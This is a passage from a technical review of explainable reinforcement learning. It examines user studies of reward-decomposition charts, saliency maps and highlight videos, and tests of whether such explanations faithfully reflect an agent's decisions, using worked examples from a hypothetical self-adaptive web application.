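A flaw in the agent provides better evidence that people learned something from the bars. Anderson and colleagues had trained the agent with the Sarsa-style method, which learns values for a policy that still makes random trials. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked its allies at random. Its values therefore still included large expected losses from such attacks after the random trials had stopped, even for actions aimed at enemies. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, noticed that the agent overestimated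 the risk of harming its allies. They had no training in AI, and nobody had told them to look for a fault. But about 60 people had seen the bars, so most of them missed the flaw.

### Predictions barely improved

The predictions in the same experiment are less encouraging. Participants saw each explanation only after they had answered, so it could help only with later decisions. Accuracy varied widely from decision to decision but did not improve over the session, and no group was consistently the most accurate.

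On four of the 14 decisions, at least 75% of the control group predicted correctly, so an explanation could not have helped much. On two others, where the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group did better than random guessing. Reward bars seem to have helped with one counterintuitive choice, when the agent attacked an enemy instead of protecting an ally. Most people predicted it wrong, but 68% of those who predicted it correctly had seen the bars.

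More information sometimes made predictions worse. On three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation had the lowest accuracy and the control group had the highest. Some participants tried to take every map and bar into account, while people in the control group predicted correctly using a simple rule, such as that the agent would attack the weakest enemy. XRL-DINE could have the same problem, because its dashboard combines about a dozen measurements with rewards, actions, flags and charts.

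Gajcin and Dusparic's study of counterfactuals also asked for predictions, but it can't settle the matter because it had no group without explanations.

### Which goal matters more to the agent?

Septon and colleagues tested whether reward bars help people recognise an agent's priorities. They ran one study with a simulated highway and another with Ms. Pac-Man, and recruited 164 people online for each. After they removed participants who failed an attention check or rushed, 127 remained in the highway study and 159 in the Pac-Man study.

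Both studies had a two-by-two design. Participants saw either states selected by HIGHLIGHTS or randomly sampled states, in which common situations appear more often. They saw these states either as short videos or as still images with reward bars. This design separates the effect of the bars from the effect of the selection.

The researchers trained several agents with different rewards. One highway agent, for instance, received 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for driving in the right-hand lane. Participants compared two goals at a time and said which one the agent prioritized, or that it had no preference.

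Reward bars improved people's answers in both studies. In the highway study, both groups with bars did significantly better than both groups without them, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018. The same was true in the Pac-Man study, with all p-values below 0.001. Selecting states with HIGHLIGHTS instead of at random helped people who watched Pac-Man videos (p = 0.002) but not people who watched highway videos. Among people who saw bars, the selection method made no significant difference in either study. Sequeira and Gervasio had found that the choice of moments can change viewers' conclusions a great deal, but their viewers saw no reward values.

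People still made mistakes on the harder comparisons. The table gives the share who recognised that one highway agent preferred speed to changing lanes, and that one Pac-Man agent preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills.

| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes | Ghosts over pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of random states | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of HIGHLIGHTS states | 26% | 30% |
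| Images of random states with reward bars | 44% | 20% |
| Images of HIGHLIGHTS states with reward bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. For the highway agent, people who saw videos did worse than guessing, perhaps because lane changes are easier to see than speed changes. The bars corrected this impression for about half of those who saw them. For the Pac-Man agent, no group did better than guessing. Septon and colleagues point to such cases as a sign that bars and HIGHLIGHTS work well together, but the margins of error are wide, and in the Pac-Man comparison HIGHLIGHTS alone did as well as the two together.

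### Why the bars did so well

Septon and colleagues suggest that the task may have favoured reward bars. Participants had to say which reward the agent prioritised most, and the chart had a labelled bar for each reward. As in the XRL-DINE study, they could read the answer directly from the chart. The comparison with video is still informative, because people who only watched the agent's behaviour often got its priorities wrong.

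In the Pac-Man study, the reward formula did not directly determine what the agents preferred, so the researchers decided on the correct answers by watching each agent play and looking at its action values. The bars showed participants the same kind of values. A participant may therefore have agreed with the researchers because both read the same numbers in the same way, whether or not those numbers described the agent's behaviour. The highway study doesn't have this problem, because its correct answers followed from the rewards used in training, but its results were less clear-cut.

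The Pac-Man charts showed bars only for the action the agent chose. Viewers could see which channel had the highest value, but not whether that value would have been lower for another action. A channel could therefore have the longest bar without influencing the choice. The highway charts showed all actions, so viewers could check whether a channel's value differed between them.

Septon and colleagues also trained their agents with HRA, the method whose channel values describe what each channel could earn if nothing else mattered. The sum of these values determines which action the agent takes, so in that sense they reflect the agent's true decision-making, as Septon and colleagues say. But the bars don't show what the agent will earn in each channel, and someone who reads them as a forecast may be badly wrong. The study could not reveal such mistakes because participants never had to make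 a forecast. To check that HRA was suitable, Septon and colleagues compared its total reward in the highway simulation with that of an ordinary agent. This comparison shows that the HRA agent drives equally well, but it doesn't test whether the channel values are accurate.

### Recent tests of what people learn

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) used a harder test of whether people understand an agent's goal. The researchers trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different reward functions. One agent earned points for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and ghosts, and a third for staying alive. The fourth lost points for every moment it was alive, so it tried to die quickly. Each of 100 participants saw game states with an explanation of one agent's decision and had to say which of the four goals that agent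 was pursuing. The correct answer is known because the goal is the reward function used in training.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar situation from the agent's training | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

The expected-reward explanation is the closest of these to a reward chart, though it splits the reward by time instead of by channel. One agent, whose goal was to die, raised its average to 34.9%. People recognised this agent in 50.5% of cases because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, but they averaged about 30% for the other three goals. Without labels for the separate goals, people learned little from the numbers beyond their sign. Reward bars with names such as "eating ghosts" might well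 have done better, but Towers and colleagues did not test them.

Saliency maps misled participants, whose most common answer was wrong for each of the four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that neural networks rely on different features for a goal than people consider important. Participants told only the agent's next action tended to assume that its goal was to survive or eat dots. If people generally expect agents to have sensible goals, this is a problem for debugging, because a mistake in a reward function can produce a goal that makes no sense.

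*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested whether people could judge if an update had improved an agent by watching side-by-side demonstrations of its behaviour. It compared four ways of choosing the demonstrations. Clips that emphasised an important contrast led to more accurate judgements than clips from the same situation or from random situations. They also helped people generalise about the agent's policy and adjust their trust to its actual quality. Without these clips, people tended to assume that feedback always makes an agent better. An operator could easily assume the same of a system that learns online, where performance may also get worse, so showing old and new decisions together could be useful there too.

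### Being right and feeling sure

The studies measure different things under the name of understanding.

| What participants did | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questions about a recording with the dashboard open | Metzger and colleagues | 76% correct, against 21% for random answers |
| Compared an agent's priorities | Septon and colleagues | Better with reward bars in both studies |
| Identified an agent's goal | Towers and colleagues | Clearly better than guessing with only one of four explanations |
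| Described how an agent decides | Anderson and colleagues | Better with reward bars and saliency maps together |
| Predicted an agent's next action | Anderson and colleagues | No consistent benefit |

The results get weaker as the screen shows the answer less directly. This comparison is rough because the studies differ in their agents, participants and scoring. Still, Anderson and colleagues found the same difference within one experiment, where the people who described the agent best were sometimes the worst at predicting it. Someone may understand that an agent gives heavy weight to damage to its allies without being able to calculate how that affects a particular choice.

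Opinions about an explanation are a poor substitute for any of these measures. In the study by Towers and colleagues, participants rated how well they understood an explanation and how easily they could identify the goal with it, but neither rating correlated with their accuracy. Participants were generally overconfident. Their more confident answers were more often correct with the training videos, but less often correct when they knew only the agent's next action.

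Septon and colleagues also found that reward bars improved people's answers compared with videos but made them no more satisfied or confident. In the highway study, satisfaction did not differ between the groups. In the Pac-Man study, people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos were about as satisfied as people who saw reward bars, although their answers were significantly worse.

The positive ratings for XRL-DINE show that people might be willing to use it, but not that they understood the policy. Metzger and colleagues asked for the ratings after the tasks, so participants had at least some experience with the dashboard. It would be more useful to compare each participant's rating with their task score. If participants who scored poorly found the dashboard as useful as those who scored well, their trust in it might be misplaced.

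### Working engineers and time pressure

Very few participants in these studies do the work that the explanations are meant to support. The XRL-DINE study of 2023 had six participants from industry, and Anderson and colleagues deliberately excluded anyone with training in AI. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) is a rare exception. It tested explanations in ordinary language with 14 people. Seven developed reinforcement learning models, including four working engineers, and the other seven used such models. One aim was to find out whether the explanations help developers detect abnormal behaviour. An engineer would want similar help from XRL-DINE, but the groups were very small and the agents played games.

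None of these studies followed an operator responsible for a live system. Such an operator would know the application much better than a student who has just read an introduction, and might recognise a strange decision without a chart. They would also have other work to do, and a wrong intervention would have real consequences.

Time is also likely to be a problem. Participants in the XRL-DINE study took an average of 77 seconds per question, including reading it and choosing an answer, and they already knew which time step to look at. For an application that decides once a minute, the dashboard, like RACCER, would therefore be more useful for reviewing past decisions than for intervening in current ones.

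Anderson and colleagues gave people eight minutes for most decisions, but some still ran out of time. People who had both reward bars and saliency maps accounted for 63% of these cases. The extra time they took was also more than the sum of the extra times for reward bars alone and saliency maps alone. Combining the two explanations evidently takes additional time, and XRL-DINE's linked charts also require readers to combine information.

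*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) tested explanations under much greater time pressure. In the experiment, 38 people played a cooperative cooking game with a learned agent in four sessions of 80 seconds each. The kitchen had a counter in the middle, so the players easily got in each other's way. One group received written explanations while they played, another heard spoken ones, and a third received none. Participants rated their workload after each session, which matters because reading or listening to an explanation takes attention away from the task. With only about 13 people in each group, the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit or burden, and coordinating moves in a kitchen is quite different from supervising servers. An operator would usually have more than 80 seconds, though perhaps not much more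 during an outage.

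## Do the explanations give the policy's real reasons?

A user study can show whether people read a reward chart correctly, but not whether the chart accurately represents the policy. Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires testing it against the policy itself.

### The case for yes

There is good reason to think reward decomposition is faithful, because the policy adds up the channel values to find its greedy action. The chart therefore shows an engineer intermediate results of the calculation that selected the action. Septon and colleagues make this argument when they compare reward decomposition with saliency maps. The agent learns the decomposition during training as part of its decision model, whereas saliency maps come from a separate analysis after training and may not match how the model decides.

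The policy would run exactly as before without the program that draws the saliency maps, but it might choose a different action if an engineer deleted one channel's output.

Saliency maps have also misled researchers. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from Breakout, a game in which the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. The maps highlighted the tunnel that forms in the wall, which suggested that agents had learned to aim at tunnels. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the bricks near the tunnel, the highlighting vanished. Milani and colleagues consider saliency insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because the conclusions people draw from it are so subjective.

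The argument for reward decomposition is sound, but it shows only that the policy used the numbers in the explanation to make its decision. A reader can draw at least four conclusions from those numbers, and each needs its own test.

| What a reader may conclude | How to test it |
|---|---|
| These values fixed the choice | Recalculate the choice with a channel left out |
| The application will earn these amounts | Compare the values with rewards from simulated runs |
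| A channel's highest-valued action is what that goal alone would choose | Train an agent on that goal alone |
| The label explains why the network values the action | Change the measurements and see how the values respond |

### Did these values fix the choice?

The explanation of a greedy action gives the policy's real reasons if the chart shows the values that the program added up, because the greedy action is the one with the highest total. SWIM's reward formula multiplies satisfaction by 4 and revenue by 2, so a chart of unweighted values could make the wrong action look best. A program can check for this by adding up the displayed values for each action and testing whether the action with the highest total matches the greedy action in the log.

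Whether a particular channel mattered is a separate question. The simplest way to answer it is a deletion test, which leaves that channel out of the sum and checks whether the greedy action changes. These are the results for the invented afternoon state.

| Channel left out | No Adaptation | Add Server | Remove Server | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | No Adaptation |
| Satisfaction | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | Add Server |
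| Revenue | 13.0 | 11.8 | 11.5 | No Adaptation |
| Costs | 14.0 | 14.3 | 11.5 | Add Server |

The choice depended on satisfaction and costs, but not on revenue, which favoured Add Server anyway. Costs are easy to overlook because they make up only 0.5 of the 3.0 in No Adaptation's relative column. Feit and colleagues found the same pattern at step 13 of the SWIM scenario.

Deleting one channel at a time can miss a reason if the remaining channels still produce the same choice. Suppose No Adaptation led its only alternative by 2 in satisfaction and by 2 in costs, and trailed by 1 in revenue. Its total lead would be 3. Deleting either satisfaction or costs would leave it ahead by 1, so the choice would change only if both were deleted. A minimal sufficient explanation would contain only one of the two goals, since either outweighs the loss of revenue. Juozapaitis and colleagues break such ties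 by lexicographic order, so which goal an engineer reads about might depend only on its name.

Retraining the system without a channel is a different test from changing the input to a fixed model. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) also make this distinction in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Their framework covers tests that change the input, and they note that tests that retrain the model need additional structure.

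For the web application, deleting costs from the sum and retraining without them can give opposite results. With costs deleted, the application adds a server in the afternoon. A policy retrained without costs would add servers freely later on, so waiting a minute would do less harm. Its values for satisfaction and revenue might add up to 15.7 for No Adaptation and 15.6 for Add Server, in which case it would still choose No Adaptation. It might also have started every available server by noon and never have been in this state. Because retraining produces a different policy, only the deletion test shows how this policy's values affected this decision.

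### Will the application earn what the bars show?

A channel value is also a forecast. A revenue value of 4.0 for No Adaptation means that the application should collect an average discounted revenue reward of 4.0 if it changes nothing now and then follows its policy. This forecast can be wrong even though the value determined the choice. The agents trained with HRA are the clearest example, because they chose actions by adding up their channel values but did not earn the rewards those values predicted.

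The drQ theorem rules out such errors in the long run, but only for values stored in a table. Updating one table entry leaves the others unchanged, but updating a neural network changes weights that many states share, so correcting the estimate for one traffic level can make the estimate for another less accurate. The theorem also requires unlimited updates for every state, and this condition fails with continuous measurements because most exact states never recur. Finally, a network of limited size, unlike a table, may be unable to represent the correct values.

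Channel values also have a weakness that the total does not share. Each channel's target uses the next action with the highest total, so when two totals are close, a small error can change the action that every channel learns from. Suppose the next state is the afternoon state, the discount factor is 0.9, and an error of just over 0.2 puts Add Server ahead of No Adaptation. The target for the total hardly changes, but the revenue target rises by about 0.9, because it now uses Add Server's 5.0 instead of No Adaptation's 4.0, and the satisfaction target falls by about 0.6. If the network's errors never fall below 0.2, the targets may keep switching between the two actions. The channel values could then remain unreliable even though the totals are good enough to run a website.

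An engineer with a simulator can check the forecasts directly:

1. Fix the policy's weights and switch off exploration.
2. Start the simulator in the recorded state and take the action in question.
3. Let the policy choose all later actions, and add up the discounted rewards in each channel.
4. Repeat the run many times and average the results.

In symbols, the estimate for channel c from N runs is

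G_c(s, a) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t × r_c,t,i

where r_c,t,i is the reward in channel c at step t of run i. The runs have to be long. With a discount factor of 0.99, it takes about 460 steps before the remaining rewards carry less than 1% of the total weight. There also have to be many of them. If the sum in one channel varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2, then 400 runs give an average with a standard error of 0.1, which is still too coarse for a lead of 0.2. Using the same simulated traffic for both actions removes much of the noise from the comparison.

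The explanation depends on the differences between actions, so these matter more than the levels. An invented result for the afternoon state might look like this.

| No Adaptation minus Add Server | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned values | +0.7 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Average of simulated runs | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

In this case the application was right to change nothing, but the chart is wrong about the benefits. An extra server would, as expected, slightly increase user satisfaction, and the only advantage of not adding one is the money saved. Even so, the high estimate for satisfaction did decide the choice. An engineer needs the first row to see why the policy acted and the second to judge whether it acted well.

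The check is only as reliable as the simulator. On a live site without a simulator, an engineer can compare forecasts with the rewards that followed, but almost only for actions the policy took. Every comparison in the chart also depends on the values of the rejected actions, which remain largely unchecked.

Some published fidelity scores measure how closely an explanation matches the agent's own estimates. *xSRL* (2024), for example, explains agents that have one value for their task and another for risk, and part of its evaluation compares its explanations with the values that the agent's policy produces. This is a sensible test of an explanation that approximates the agent, but an explanation can match the agent's risk estimate perfectly even when that estimate is wrong.

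### Is it what the goal alone would choose?

XRL-DINE's text template begins, "To reach the goal Revenue, I should actually choose action Add Server." Metzger and colleagues describe this action as the one the reward channel's sub-agent would have chosen "in isolation", but on its own the sub-agent might have chosen a different action.

For example, a system might have two goals, high revenue and low costs, with no discounting. Action a leads to a state where a further move would bring in 10 of revenue but cost 20. The policy does not make that move, because it would lose 10 overall. Action b brings in 2 of revenue immediately, and nothing follows.

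| Course of events | Revenue | Costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action a, then no further move | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action a, then the expensive move | 10 | −20 | −10 |
| Action b | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the revenue channel, action a has a value of 0, because that is what the policy will earn after taking it, and action b has a value of 2, so b has the highest value. An agent that maximized only revenue would choose a, then make the expensive move and collect 10.

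If there were also an action c that brought in 1 of revenue and saved 3 in costs, the system would choose it for its total of 4. The revenue channel would still have its highest value for b, so XRL-DINE could flag the decision and write on the dashboard that the system should choose b to reach the revenue goal. But a revenue-only agent would earn just 2 out of a possible 10 by choosing b.

Better training would not help, because all the values in this example are exactly right. The revenue value of action a is 0 if it forecasts what the policy will earn, and 10 if it measures what a policy pursuing only revenue could earn. The drQ rule learns the 0 and HRA learns the 10. Whenever one goal later restrains another, these two values differ, so a single number can't represent both.

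In general, the maximum reward for a goal optimized alone is at least its channel value, and the gap is widest where the other goals limit its reward most. SWIM's revenue flags for Add Server are probably a practical example of this gap.

To show what the system would do if it pursued each goal alone, a developer could give the network extra outputs that learn from the best next action for that goal and are left out of the sum. These outputs would have to learn from states that the existing policy visits, though, and a revenue-only policy might soon reach other states. It would be easier to reword the explanation: "If the application added a server now and followed its usual policy afterwards, its expected revenue would be highest."

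### What the label leaves out

The label "User Satisfaction" identifies the reward whose future sum the network is estimating, but not the measurements behind the estimate. An engineer may read the label as "pages were slow", but the estimate could have depended on the number of servers, the time since the last change or any other input. Lu and colleagues call this the main limitation of reward decomposition. Milani and colleagues also write that reward charts need further explanation before anyone can act on them, and suggest tracing which experiences influenced each channel's estimate.

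*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) studies one way the missing information can hide a fault. *Causal confusion* occurs when an agent relies on a correlation between measurements that does not hold in every situation. In the paper's example, a medical system learns to associate arm pain with heart attacks, and then recommends emergency care for a patient with a minor arm injury.

A self-adaptive system creates such correlations by its own actions. The invented web application adds servers when traffic is heavy, so high server counts and heavy traffic coincide in its records. Its network might learn to treat a large number of servers as a sign of heavy traffic. If an engineer then started five servers by hand for a test on a quiet night, the application would lower its dimmer as if the site were crowded. The chart would show that satisfaction favoured lowering the dimmer. This would be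 correct about the channel values, but it would send the engineer looking for slow pages that don't exist.

ReCCoVER looks for this kind of fault before an agent is deployed. It selects states where the agent's state value is at a local maximum. In each state, it changes one measurement, which breaks that measurement's usual correlation with the others, and then lets the policy run for a few steps. It considers only unfamiliar combinations of measurements, which in the experiments meant those that had occurred at most once in the agent's recorded experience.

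If the policy fails after such a change, the task may have become impossible. ReCCoVER therefore also trains a network to learn a separate policy for each of several subsets of the measurements. If one of those policies succeeds where the original fails, the task was still possible, and the original probably relied on a measurement it should have ignored.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested this on two small simulations, with policies they had deliberately trained to be confused. In the first, a taxi policy learned to rely on a description of the passenger that usually revealed the destination, because the destination itself was scrambled during training. ReCCoVER examined 16 states and detected confusion in four, one for each possible destination, all when the taxi should drop off its passenger. In the second, a driving policy learned to follow the car ahead and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER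 examined two states and detected confusion in the one at the light, where the policy drove through on red if the other car did. It detected no confusion in new policies that relied on the right measurements in those situations.

A reward chart would probably not have shown either fault. As long as the other car obeys the light, the confused policy and a sound one drive the same way and earn the same rewards, so their channel values should also be similar.

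These experiments show that the method can find a fault that the researchers planted, but not how often it finds unexpected ones. Gajcin and Dusparic limited the search to four subsets of measurements for the taxi and three for the traffic simulation, and each list included a subset without the misleading measurement. The twelve measurements on the SWIM dashboard have 4,096 possible subsets. Gajcin and Dusparic call their work exploratory and name scalability as one of the two main things to improve.

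### Which measurements does each channel use?

Lu and colleagues start from reward decomposition and try to find which parts of the state are responsible for each reward channel. In one of their test cases, the game Gopher, a farmer protects carrots from a gopher, and the agent earns 0.8 for hitting the gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole in the ground. They drew a saliency map of the ground channel's value for a state where the agent had just filled a hole. The map highlighted the scoreboard, which changes as a result of the reward and so can't be its cause.

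This evidence gives reason to doubt the label "ground", but it does not prove that the network used the score, because it is itself a saliency map with all the weaknesses of the Breakout example. Changing the digits on the scoreboard and checking whether the channel value changes would be a more direct test.

Their own method, *causal state distillation*, learns a mask for each channel that lets only part of the state through. Training pushes the masks towards several properties:

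- What remains has to be sufficient to predict the channel's reward.
- Each mask should let through as little as possible.
- Masks for different channels should share little information.
- Changes to parts known to be irrelevant, such as the scoreboard, should not alter the result.

One version, R-Mask, finds what is needed to predict the rewards, while the agent still chooses its actions from the full state. In the other, Q-Mask, the agent must choose its actions from the masked state, so the masks become part of the decision.

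For R-Mask, Lu and colleagues measured fidelity as the share of decisions that stay the same when the agent receives the masked state instead of the full one. Fidelity was about 85% in Gopher and 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, so in roughly a third of the Ms. Pac-Man decisions the masks had removed something the choice depended on. A version that did not favour small, separate masks reached 88% in Ms. Pac-Man, but its masks let through most of the state and so explain less.

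Q-Mask avoids that problem by design, but its return in Ms. Pac-Man was lower (19.75, against 27.86 for R-Mask) and its masks looked less distinct. Lu and colleagues suggest that an agent trained this way may still connect its success with the changing score. In a simple grid game with known causes, however, Q-Mask matched those causes better than R-Mask did.

That result is encouraging for a web application, which records a dozen named measurements rather than thousands of pixels. But Lu and colleagues also warn of difficulties when rewards depend on each other, as satisfaction, revenue and costs do in SWIM.

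### What the display adds

A reader can infer the wrong reason from the display even if every value is accurate. One cause is the 0.1 penalty for making a change, which Feit and colleagues apparently subtract from every channel of SWIM's reward.

If the same is true of the invented application, the immediate penalty alone accounts for 0.1 of No Adaptation's advantage in each channel, or 0.3 in total. Giving the penalty its own channel changes the comparison with Add Server as follows.

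| No Adaptation minus Add Server | Satisfaction | Revenue | Costs | Penalty for changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty mixed in | +0.7 | −1.0 | +0.5 | – | +0.2 |
| Penalty separate | +0.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Without the penalty for frequent changes, Add Server would be ahead by 0.1, so the penalty helped determine the choice. The usual chart has no bar for it, and a deletion test on the three original channels can't detect it either.

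The weights could make the mixture more lopsided. If the program subtracts 0.1 from each channel before it applies SWIM's weights, the satisfaction channel contains a penalty of 0.4 and the costs channel one of 0.1, so most of the penalty would appear under user satisfaction. Neither Feit and colleagues nor Metzger and colleagues specify whether the program subtracts the penalty before or after it applies the weights.

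The relative dominance chart has a different problem, because each bar's length depends on the worst available action. In the afternoon state, No Adaptation's satisfaction bar is 10.0 − 8.0 = 2.0. If the developers add a fourth action with a satisfaction value of −10, the bar grows to 10.0 − (−10) = 20.0, even though No Adaptation still leads Add Server by 0.7 in satisfaction and 0.2 overall. If the new action changes no other minimum, satisfaction's share of the column rises from 67% to 95%.

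The choice of fourth action can also change which channel appears to dominate. If the new action had a costs value of −10 instead, No Adaptation's costs bar would rise from 0.5 to 13.0 and become the longest. If the program takes the longest relative bar as the dominant channel, the reason in XRL-DINE's sentence would change from satisfaction to costs, even though the decision and the leading alternatives stayed the same.

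This can happen without any new action. If Add Server becomes illegal because the application has reached its maximum number of servers, SWIM's penalty for illegal actions may give Add Server the lowest value in all three channels, which would lengthen the bars for every other action. An engineer comparing two moments could mistake the longer bars for a change in the policy's priorities. The deletion test and the difference between two actions avoid this problem because any amount subtracted from all of a channel's values cancels out.

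### Recent tests of faithfulness

Researchers commonly test an explanation of a reinforcement learning agent by altering the features or states it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls (*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A larger fall counts as higher fidelity. They can also alter what the explanation marks as unimportant, which should have little effect on performance.

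This test measures whether something affects performance, which is not quite the same as whether it was the reason for a decision. In the afternoon, the application would lose only 0.2 by adding a server. Costs determined that choice, but a test based on total reward would barely detect the change.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, test the individual statements in a draft explanation instead. Their method, FAX, is for systems in which a language model selects explanation tools and puts the results into words. To test the statement that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it wanted to gather iron, FAX can remove the iron from the recorded state and rerun the policy. If the action stays the same, FAX counts the statement as refuted and removes or rewrites it. It keeps statements that pass, and omits or qualifies those it can't settle.

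To evaluate the method, Kim and colleagues trained three policies in Crafter, an open-world game that requires long-term planning. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. These habits make it harder for a language model to succeed using only general knowledge of the game. For each explanation in 41 scenarios, another language model wrote five predictions of how the policy would act in edited states. The researchers then ran the policy to check the predictions.

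| Method | Correct predictions | Fluency score |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer dashboard | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Naive language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Structured use of tools, no verification | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| The same, with general self-reflection | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |

Asking the language model to reflect on its draft made almost no difference, so the improvement came from running the policy. The naive language model wrote almost perfect prose but scored lowest on correct predictions.

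Kim and colleagues warn against reading 0.46 as the share of true statements in an explanation. Each explanation is tested on different predictions, and one with a few simple statements may get easier ones. The test may also favour FAX, because FAX keeps statements that survive changes to the state and the benchmark scores explanations using the same kind of change. The refutation rule can discard true reasons. If either of two measurements alone is enough to produce the action, changing only one leaves the action the same, as in the deletion test with surplus reasons.

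Kim and colleagues treat a tool as inherently faithful if running the policy can show whether its central claim is true. They put counterfactuals and direct edits to the state in this group. They class HIGHLIGHTS as potentially noisy, along with SHAP, a common method for scoring how much each input contributed to an output. They did not include reward decomposition, but it would meet their definition when it states that the channel values add up to this choice, because running the network is enough to check that. Checking the forecast also requires an environment to run the policy in, and checking a statement about what revenue alone would choose requires another policy.

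### What should count as faithful?

Some researchers doubt that faithfulness scores are very useful. Shanklin and colleagues cite one paper that finds some faithfulness measures too unreliable for real use, and another that questions whether faithfulness is a sensible aim for one type of neural network. Their own study of explanations that score or select input features shows that common measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* tests whether the selected features alone support the model's output, and *comprehensiveness* tests whether the output loses support without them. A third measure, *infidelity*, compares the changes in output that the explanation predicts with those that occur.

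Shanklin and colleagues reply to the sceptics that the measures often disagree because they test different claims. Calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it is supposed to claim, which changes should test it, or how to combine the results. The purpose of the explanation can settle some of these choices. In the United States, for example, lenders who refuse credit have to give the principal reasons. This legal requirement supports some of the choices in one bank's method of selecting reasons but doesn't settle others.

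The two tests disagree less about reward channels because the channels' contributions add up to the total. In the afternoon, No Adaptation leads Add Server by 0.2. If a set of channels gives it a lead of k, the remaining channels give it a lead of 0.2 − k. A set that supports the choice more strongly on its own therefore leaves less support when removed, so for any two actions, both tests rank the sets in the same order. The tests can still differ on whether a set passes. In the example with surplus reasons, satisfaction was enough to produce the choice, but removing it did not change the choice.

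Shanklin and colleagues also discuss Jacovi and Goldberg's proposal that an explanation should be faithful to the causal chain that people attribute to it. By that standard, a chart's accuracy depends partly on how readers interpret it. If engineers take "User Satisfaction" to mean that the policy responded to slow pages, the chart is accurate only if the channel values add up correctly and the estimate depends on response time.

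*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) is more optimistic, though it studies language models that explain their own answers. It judges an explanation by whether an observer predicts the model's answers to similar questions better with it than without it, and finds that the models' explanations do help. One could test reward charts the same way, by asking whether a chart from the afternoon improves predictions of the system's decisions in slightly heavier traffic. Expectations should be modest, since the reward bars in the strategy-game experiment did not consistently improve predictions.

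An explanation can also pass this test while giving the wrong reason. Someone told that the confused taxi policy "drives to the passenger's destination" will predict its route correctly whenever the passenger's description matches the destination, even though the policy never uses the destination. Their predictions will go wrong only if the related inputs include a passenger whose description points to the wrong place.
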